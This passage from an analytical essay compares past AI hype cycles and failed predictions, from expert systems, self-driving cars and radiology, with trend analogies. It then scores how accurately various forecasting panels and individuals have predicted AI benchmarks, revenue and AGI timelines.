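Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as bold academic ideas that start-ups rushed to sell. Relational databases became standard in business and made Oracle one of the world's most successful companies. An investor in the early 1980s could hardly have told the two technologies apart by the level of excitement about them.

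AI capabilities also kept improving during the winter. Researchers kept working on neural networks under names such as machine learning and pattern recognition, and most of today's AI descends from that work. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, when AI was still out of fashion.

### Self-driving cars

In August 2016 Ford promised to have cars without steering wheels or pedals in large-scale ride-hailing service by 2021. Two months later Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. Tesla also released a video of a car apparently driving itself, but one of its engineers later testified that the company had staged it on a route mapped in advance.

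Self-driving cars could already handle most driving in 2016, but they couldn't handle enough rare situations to do without a human driver, and their mistakes could kill people. In 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in 2024.

Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. In May 2024 it reported 50,000 paid rides a week across all its cities. In September 2026 it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California, or about 357,000 a week, according to regulators' data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Its weekly rides have doubled about every ten months, even though the 2026 figure covers only California.

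The service still runs nearly half its miles without a passenger, which raises the cost of each ride. In *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*, Tidmarsh (2026) reports that ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked and earned less since Waymo arrived, though other market changes could also be responsible.

Self-driving cars did not reach a dead end when Argo closed, but the promises made in 2016 were badly wrong about how soon most people could use one.

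### Hinton and the radiologists

At a 2016 conference in Toronto, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most. Ten years later, the United States has about 10% more active radiologists, according to an economist quoted in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez). Employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs in May 2026, and average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) reports that the San Francisco Bay Area also has a shortage of 600 imaging technicians.

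Hinton was partly wrong about how capable AI would become. A Spanish radiologist interviewed in Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos* says that on emergency scans of the chest, bones and muscles, AI is about as good as an ordinary radiologist but worse than a specialist. AI also flags harmless features as possible tumours, which can lead to unnecessary tests.

Hospitals have still shown interest in the technology. Assodigitale's *L'IA non sostituisce i radiologi, ma ne trasforma profondamente il lavoro* (2026) reports that radiology accounts for about three quarters of the 1,400 AI medical devices authorised in the United States.

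Hinton's bigger mistake was to treat reading scans as the whole job. Radiologists also advise other doctors, and some carry out procedures. Medicare and Medicaid, the big public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading. Hinton said in 2025 that he had been talking only about image analysis.

Higher demand can also cancel out the labour that AI saves. Suppose radiologists spend half their time reading scans, and AI cuts that part by 30%. The same number of scans then needs 85% as much work. If the number of scans rises by 29%, hospitals need

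1.29 × 0.85 ≈ 1.10

times as many radiologists as before. These percentages are invented, but they show how a useful tool and a 10% rise in employment can go together.

A more accurate AI wouldn't necessarily make radiologists redundant. Curtis Langlotz of Stanford University imagines a system that finds 95% of lung nodules, while radiologists find 90%. If their mistakes were independent, the two together would find 99.5%. If they tend to miss the same nodules, the radiologists add less.

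The radiology case is good evidence against inferring job losses from a test score, but weaker evidence about AI that could do all of a radiologist's work, because hospitals have had only narrow tools so far.

### How late were the promises?

The table compares some of these predictions with what happened. Google co-founder Sergey Brin made the 2012 prediction about ordinary people riding in self-driving cars. John Zimmer, then president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, made the prediction about Lyft's rides.

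| Prediction | Made | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer is world chess champion | 1957 | 1967 | Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
| A computer proves an important new theorem | 1957 | 1967 | 1996 at the earliest, with the Robbins conjecture |
| Machines can do every human job in an organisation | 1960 | before 1985 | not yet |
| Ordinary people can ride in self-driving cars | 2012 | 2017 | 2020, in part of Phoenix |
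| Most Lyft rides are in self-driving cars | 2016 | 2021 | not yet |
| AI reads scans better than radiologists | 2016 | 2021, or 2026 at most | about as well as non-specialists on some scans |

Forecasters did best when they predicted that a machine would do one well-defined thing. Chess took 40 years instead of the predicted ten, and public rides in driverless cars took eight instead of five. The predictions about whole organisations and markets remain unfulfilled, because they also depended on machines coping with varied work and on people changing how they worked. Today's forecasts of superhuman AI researchers fall between these two kinds, because AI research includes many tasks whose results a computer can check but also requires judgement about which questions to pursue.

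### Gartner's hype cycle

Many people expect AI to follow the hype cycle, a chart that the analyst Jackie Fenn introduced at the consultancy Gartner in 1995. In the chart, expectations for a technology rise to a "peak of inflated expectations", fall into a "trough of disillusionment", then climb a "slope of enlightenment" to a "plateau of productivity". The vertical axis has no units, and Gartner's analysts place each technology on the curve by judgement.

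In Gartner's hype cycle, a technology reaches the plateau when it has proved useful and mainstream adoption is taking off, usually when 20% to 30% of potential users have it. This doesn't mean its capabilities have leveled off, and the technology can keep improving for decades afterward. Gartner put generative AI at the peak in 2023 and in the trough in 2025, but the best models kept improving quickly.

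Few technologies follow the whole of Gartner's hype cycle. In 2016 the venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's charts of emerging technologies since 2000. Of more than 200 technologies, he thought only a handful, including cloud computing and 3D printing, had moved through the cycle even roughly as expected. Over 50 appeared on the charts for only one year. In 2024 The Economist estimated that about a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through disappointment to widespread use, and that six in ten of those that reach the disappointment stage never recover.

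Harro van Lente, Charlotte Spitters and Alexander Peine compared internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors in 2013 and found that hype and disappointment followed a different pattern in each. These studies all rely on judgements about what counts as hype or success, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but together they are good evidence that a trough doesn't guarantee a recovery. The chart is a decent reminder that expectations rise and fall, but it is a poor tool for predicting what AI will be able to do in 2030.

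### Trends that continued and one that stopped

Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives solar power as a counterexample. For years, the main scenarios of the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, showed yearly installations staying roughly flat. Instead, they doubled about every three years, from about 17 gigawatts of new capacity worldwide in 2010 to about 140 in 2020 and over 400 in 2023.

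The IEA says its scenarios show the results of stated policies and are not forecasts, which excuses some of the error. But the scenarios also underestimated a feedback loop. Each doubling of the total number of solar panels produced has cut their price by roughly 20%, cheaper panels sell better, and higher sales bring the next doubling sooner.

Solar power is a better comparison for AI's adoption than for its capability. Installations grew quickly because panels became cheap. Over the same period, the share of sunlight that a typical commercial panel turns into electricity rose only from about 15% to 22%, and a standard silicon cell can't get much past 30%.

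Whether progress in computer chips appears to have leveled off depends on the measure. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Nvidia's Blackwell had 208 billion in 2024, spread over two joined chips. Transistor counts therefore doubled about every two years, despite many predictions that the doubling would stop. Yet clock speeds have risen very little since the mid-2000s, because faster chips got too hot. Clock speed alone would have suggested a plateau, although computers kept getting more powerful.

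The air speed record really did flatten. It rose from 976 km/h in 1945 to 3,331 km/h in 1965. The SR-71, an American spy plane, raised it to 3,530 km/h in 1976, and no aircraft has beaten that in the 50 years since. Part of the reason is heat. A plane compresses the air in front of it, and the air's temperature there is roughly

T0 = T × (1 + 0.2M²)

where T is the surrounding temperature in kelvins and M is the plane's speed as a multiple of the speed of sound. At high altitude, where the air is about −56 °C, this gives about 120 °C at twice the speed of sound, 420 °C at the SR-71's 3.3 times and over 1,000 °C at five times. Engineers had to build the SR-71 mostly of titanium, and a much faster plane would have needed more exotic materials.

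But people could build faster craft. The X-15 rocket plane had already exceeded 7,200 km/h in 1967, although it doesn't hold the record because a bomber carried it into the air. The reason to pay for more speed disappeared. Satellites could photograph enemy territory without risking a pilot, and airlines found that most passengers preferred cheap tickets to fast flights.

AI could level off in the same way if the next gain became very expensive just as cheaper models became good enough for most buyers. Epoch AI has evidence that prices are falling quickly, which makes this possible. But while a passenger gains little from cutting another hour off a flight, a company that wants to cure a disease or outdo a rival's software may keep finding more capability worth paying for.

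### How similar is the present boom?

The AI industry is again promising more than its products have delivered. Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. As Quiroz-Gutierrez notes, he has since argued that it may also transform and expand some kinds of work. More than three years of that period remain, but employment figures so far show no sign of losses on that scale.

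People also still mistake demonstrations for competence. In the early 1970s SHRDLU, a program by Terry Winograd, impressed researchers by answering complicated questions about a simulated table of blocks. Winograd later said he had carefully scripted its famous conversation, and the program wasn't reliable even in its tiny world. Communications of the ACM's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* warns that the name "artificial intelligence" leads customers to expect abilities that language models lack. Today's benchmarks are much harder to stage than SHRDLU's conversation, but they can still mislead buyers if real work is messier than the test.

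Governments and large companies paid for most earlier AI research, but the present boom also relies on heavy borrowing, which makes it more like the telecoms boom of the 1990s. Firms such as WorldCom and Global Crossing borrowed heavily to build networks and went bankrupt in 2002. Other companies then used the cables for the growing internet. An AI bust would also leave behind data centres and power connections, but the chips would lose their value within a few years, so they wouldn't stay useful for nearly as long as the cables.

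The clearest difference between this AI boom and earlier ones is revenue. Haigh thinks early AI depended so heavily on a few government funders because it produced little that companies would buy. In 1985, corporations spent a little over $1 billion on AI, mostly on their in-house AI departments. Anthropic alone took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. It also made large losses, so the business may still not pay for itself.

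AI also has far more users now than in the 1980s, when most people never used an expert system. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. Many of them pay nothing, but they would still give AI companies an audience after a crash.

Researchers can also measure progress better than they could in the 1970s. Lighthill had to rely mostly on papers and what people in the field told him, while METR and Epoch can compare new models with old ones. Their measurements have many flaws, but a field that had stopped improving would be unlikely to produce several years of rising scores on new tests. So a repeat of the 1970s, when the same methods failed year after year, is much less likely than a repeat of the financial part of the 1980s bust.

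### Choosing the comparison

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky recommended that forecasters start from how similar cases turned out and then adjust for what is special about the new one. The set of similar cases is called a reference class. For AI, the choice of reference class can matter more than any later adjustment.

Suppose the class is past AI booms, and the question is whether funding will collapse. A simple rule for small samples, due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, puts the chance of the next bust at

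(busts + 1) / (booms + 2)

In the popular account, both earlier booms ended in a bust, which puts the forecast at 3/4, or 75%. If Haigh is right that the first winter never happened, the forecast falls to 2/4, or 50%. Two cases can't establish much when a disagreement about the 1970s changes the forecast by 25 percentage points.

Predictions that came true late give a different kind of estimate. In November, the AI Futures Project forecast a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, about 14 months later. The next table lengthens those 14 months according to how late driverless rides and the computer chess champion arrived, and compares the results with the other classes.

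| Reference class | Question it helps with | Starting estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Past AI booms | Will funding collapse? | 50% to 75%, with no date |
| Technologies in Gartner's trough | Will a technology recover once it falls out of favour? | about 40% |
| Public rides in driverless cars, 1.6 times the promised wait | When will a superhuman AI researcher arrive? | autumn 2028 |
| A computer chess champion, 4 times the promised wait | The same | mid-2031 |
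| Solar installations and transistor counts | Can growth outlast expert doubts? | yes, for decades |
| The air speed record | Can a long trend stop for good? | yes, once buyers no longer want to pay for more |

None of these should be treated as a final forecast. Solar power and the air speed record are famous because they surprised people, so they can show what is possible but not how often it happens. The delays are a biased sample too, because they come from two well-known cases that were late. A fair sample would include promises that came true on time, which would shorten the expected delay, and promises that never came true, which would lengthen it.

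Past booms are the most useful guide to investment, and they make a serious fall in AI investment by the mid-2030s quite plausible. Self-driving cars and radiology are better guides to adoption, at least where mistakes are dangerous. Neither comparison alone supports forecasting a plateau in capability, since researchers kept making progress during the AI winter that followed the 1980s boom.

A crash would probably hurt progress more today than it did then, because leading models now need so much computing power. A sharp cut in the growth of training compute could roughly halve the pace of improvement, and the pace would fall further if researchers also ran short of chips for experiments.

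## How well forecasters of AI have done

Simon's and Hinton's predictions are famous because they failed, so they can't show how often forecasts about AI go wrong. A fairer test uses forecasts that gave a date and a probability and were scored later. Hardly anyone collected such forecasts about AI before the 2020s.

Earlier reviewers had less precise predictions to work with. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked no different from other people's. In 2016 the research group AI Impacts traced that finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Their review is a good reason to distrust predictions that human-level AI is about 20 years away, but it doesn't show that expertise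 fails to improve predictions.

### Broad panels expected too little

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, climate and biosecurity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that have known answers. The table shows the probabilities that the two groups gave to what AI systems later did.

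| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on these four, but how much better depends on how their probabilities are combined. All four results depended on how quickly language models improved, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. The experts' average probability was 24.6%, about 2.5 times the superforecasters' 9.7%. Multiplying each group's probabilities, which would be right if the results were independent, gives the experts a product about 65 times the superforecasters'. Over all 38 questions, which also covered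 subjects such as climate and weapons, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than extending the trend. The institute points out that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both. For AI, I would still start from the trend and depart from it only for a good reason.

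The institute's current panel, LEAP, has also been too cautious. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The gain amounted to only a few problems, because the section had just 15, according to a note under the post, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each and three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 raised the total solved by any model from three to five.

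The panel's forecasts for METR's 80% time horizon are more informative. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours for the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours.

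Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December means doubling about every seven months, the average pace since 2019. Doubling every four months, as horizons had recently done, would have given 6.4 hours. The experts' longer-term forecast was more cautious still. They gave even odds that a model would manage eight-hour tasks at 80% success by 2030. Getting there from 3.4 hours takes 1.2 doublings, so their two median forecasts imply that the doubling time would soon lengthen to between two and a half and just over three years. Some experts may have expected a slowdown that sharp, but perhaps few compared their two answers.

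### Enthusiasts were closer on tests and missed the revenue

People who follow AI closely and expect a lot from it have a better record on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores 421 people who answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Most found the survey through the site's newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

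| Test | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is an expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

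Two forecasts were almost exact, and some of the misses were too high and others too low, though the respondents had some help. After OpenAI's o3 raised the starting score to 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, the organisers added those figures to the survey.

The broad panels generally underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, but the enthusiasts did not. This complicates the popular theory that forecasters underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate how quickly AI will be deployed.

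The second half fits self-driving cars, radiology and the survey's question about public opinion. The median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. But the same respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, about half the actual figure of $30.4 billion.

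Part of that error came from an out-of-date starting figure. The survey gave $4.7 billion, while the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, which is still far too low.

The record better fits a narrower theory, that forecasters have been too bold where somebody had to build, install or certify equipment, and too cautious where customers could buy a service online the same day. The 2022 tournament suggests that this pattern isn't limited to AI. Its superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and its experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million and 0.60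 million. The theory still rests on a handful of cases, and revenue is weak evidence of whether customers have changed how they work.

### The AI Futures Project's moving dates

The AI Futures Project has openly revised its forecasts. In its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, AI takes over coding in March 2027, although Daniel Kokotajlo's own median for AGI was 2028 by the time the scenario came out. The group published a new model in December 2025. 一色 (Isshiki), who edits the Japanese technology site Deep Insider, reported that its central dates were May 2031 for an Automated Coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, about four years later than before. Isshiki attributed the later dates to how the model treats power shortages, slow construction and limited chip supplies.

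The dates then moved earlier again. The table gives two members' median forecasts for an Automated Coder. The first two rows come from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), and the third comes from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
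| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In August, Lifland's 80% range for this milestone ran from June 2027 to October 2070. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, he and the rest of the group said that a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, would probably arrive in 2027.

The group moved its forecast in April mainly because METR had revised its task suite, new models had kept to the fast trend, and both men had shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. At a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

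The group has also graded its own scenario. In April it estimated that real progress was moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and in August at 70% to 90%. The scenario takes 23 months to reach automated coding. At 65% of the pace, automated coding would take 35 months and arrive in March 2028, and at 90% it would arrive in May 2027. By November the group thought AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario, while Naam found performance on real tasks more than 100 times behind it. Both could be right because they measure different things, but the group chose the measures it used to grade itself.

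A simple model in the August update shows why the dates move so much. Let U be the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assume that U − 1 doubles every D months. The wait for an Automated Coder is then

D × log2((U at automation − 1) / (U today − 1))

Kokotajlo's median inputs were a speed-up of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a speed-up of 20 at automation. These inputs give a wait of 21 months. In the next table, only one input changes at a time.

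| Change to the inputs | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Speed-up today is 1.2, the top of the range in METR's trial | May 2029 |
| Speed-up today is 4, the average in an Anthropic staff survey | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Automation needs a speed-up of 32 | September 2028 |

All these inputs are defensible, yet they produce dates up to 20 months apart. A forecaster using such a model should therefore expect new data to shift the forecast by a year or more. The revisions are weak evidence of carelessness, but they are a good reason to ignore the month in any of these forecasts and look at the range.

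There is also a limit to how much a well-calibrated forecaster should move. If someone gives an event a probability p, the squared changes in that probability should add up, on average, to

p × (1 − p)

by the time the answer is known. For a forecaster who starts at 20%, that is 0.16. A single jump from 20% to 60% uses all of it, since 0.4² is also 0.16. Good forecasters sometimes make such a jump, but someone who kept making them in both directions would be overreacting to news. One move later and several moves earlier aren't enough to convict the AI Futures Project of this. Zvi Mowshowitz makes a related complaint about the November revisions, asking whether people were really so sensitive to the exact points on one chart of Anthropic's scores.

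### Brooks and Marcus

Sceptics have also made predictions with specific dates. On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, published a long list of predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to score them every January until 2050. In most of them, he predicted that something would not happen before a given year.

Brooks was right that driverless cars would spread much more slowly than the industry promised. But he also predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a limited area. Waymo opened a very similar service to the public in San Francisco in 2024. So one of the best-known sceptics was too pessimistic about deployment, which sceptics usually predict well. Brooks also expected the "next big thing" after deep learning to appear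 between 2023 and 2027. He generously counted large language models as a success for this prediction, though they are a form of deep learning.

Gary Marcus's clearest dated forecast is from May 2022, when he offered Elon Musk a bet about 2029. He listed five things that AI would still be unable to do:

- follow a film and explain accurately what is going on
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it
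- cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description
- turn arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check

Musk would win if AI managed three of the tasks, and the deadline is three years away. Claude helped write Lean code for the Riemann hypothesis, which still awaits the Clay Institute's formal recognition. That makes the last prediction look less safe than it did in 2022, although one guided project doesn't show that AI can handle arbitrary published proofs. The prediction about working in a kitchen looks safest.

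Marcus's yearly predictions are harder to score. For 2024 he expected no massive advance, no robust solution to hallucinations and only modest profits. The last two predictions held up. Whether the first did depends on whether one counts o1, that year's new reasoning model, as a massive advance. The AI Futures Project attached numbers to its predictions, which is partly why they have at times looked worse than Marcus's.

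### What the scores can't settle

So far, accuracy in one-year forecasts hasn't shown whose forecasts for 2040 to believe. A person can predict next year's test scores correctly and still misjudge how much those scores matter. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later forecast the 2025 benchmarks about equally well. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the early questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about catastrophic risk.

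More of the tournament's questions come due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts gave it 9%. Until then, almost all the scored forecasts about AI cover periods of three years or less.

Even short-term forecasts can be hard to score. In LEAP's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and asked about risks, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the suspension didn't count because the models had already been released. Someone who had predicted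 early government action would have been right in substance but received no credit for it.

### Long-range forecasts side by side

The next table lists several current forecasts. The AI Impacts figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on AI Impacts' latest survey of researchers. Metaculus is a public forecasting website.

| Forecasters | Asked | What has to happen | Forecast |
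|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, on the same condition |
| AI Impacts' researchers | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| AI Impacts' researchers | December 2024 | Every occupation can be automated | 2098 |
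| Metaculus | continuously | One system passes a long Turing test, answers exam questions, writes code and assembles a model car | early 2030s |
| appliedAI Institute | August 2026 | Capabilities improve only marginally over 36 months | 5% |

LEAP's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, which the median expert gives only an 80% chance. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40%. Under the same assumption, the experts give AGI a 75% chance of arriving by 2065. Interpolating between the two dates gives about 2057 as the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving without that assumption. The question also counts AGI as having arrived only once more than half the panel agrees that it has.

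Definitions alone don't explain the differences. AI Impacts' "every task" includes physical work, which makes it harder than LEAP's milestone, yet its date is earlier. AI Impacts' dates for every task and every job are also 56 years apart, although a machine that did every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. Between 2016 and 2024, the "every task" date moved from 2061 to 2042, a shift of 19 years, or about a third of that gap.

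Each group of respondents is also unusual. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and analysed 1,580 answers. Portfolio notes that researchers at frontier companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. The answers predate nearly all the progress of 2025 and 2026. Metaculus forecasters choose which questions to answer, and tend to be interested in the subject.

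The date forecast in AI Impacts' surveys has moved earlier each time, from 2061 to 2059, 2047 and 2042. This is weak evidence that the next date will be earlier too, because three revisions in the same direction would happen by chance a quarter of the time, and the respondents change from one survey to the next. If forecasters could rely on the drift continuing, they should already have moved their dates earlier to account for it.

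The wording can also mislead readers about what the numbers mean. An early LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and asked what percentage of the panel would choose each as the best match. Someone certain that progress will be slow might still expect a fifth of the panel to pick "rapid", so an answer of 20% is not a 20% chance of rapid progress. According to comments under its *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after critics pointed out the problem. One critic also complained, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025), that the slowest scenario was itself close to AGI. If so, panelists who expected a plateau had no option that matched their view.

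*Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026), a German outlook for European decision-makers from the appliedAI Institute, has the only forecast in the table that directly addresses a plateau. It gives a plateau a 5% chance, continued progress at the recent pace 50%, and faster progress 45%. The economists' 39% is higher, but it is for slow progress by 2030, not a plateau. The institute's definition of a plateau allows some incremental improvement, so its chance of a complete stop must be lower than 5%.

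These probabilities are the institute's judgement, and nobody can score them until 2029. Even then, people may dispute the result, since the institute gives no number for "marginally". A rise of three points a year on Epoch's index, about a fifth of the recent pace, could count as either a plateau or slow progress.
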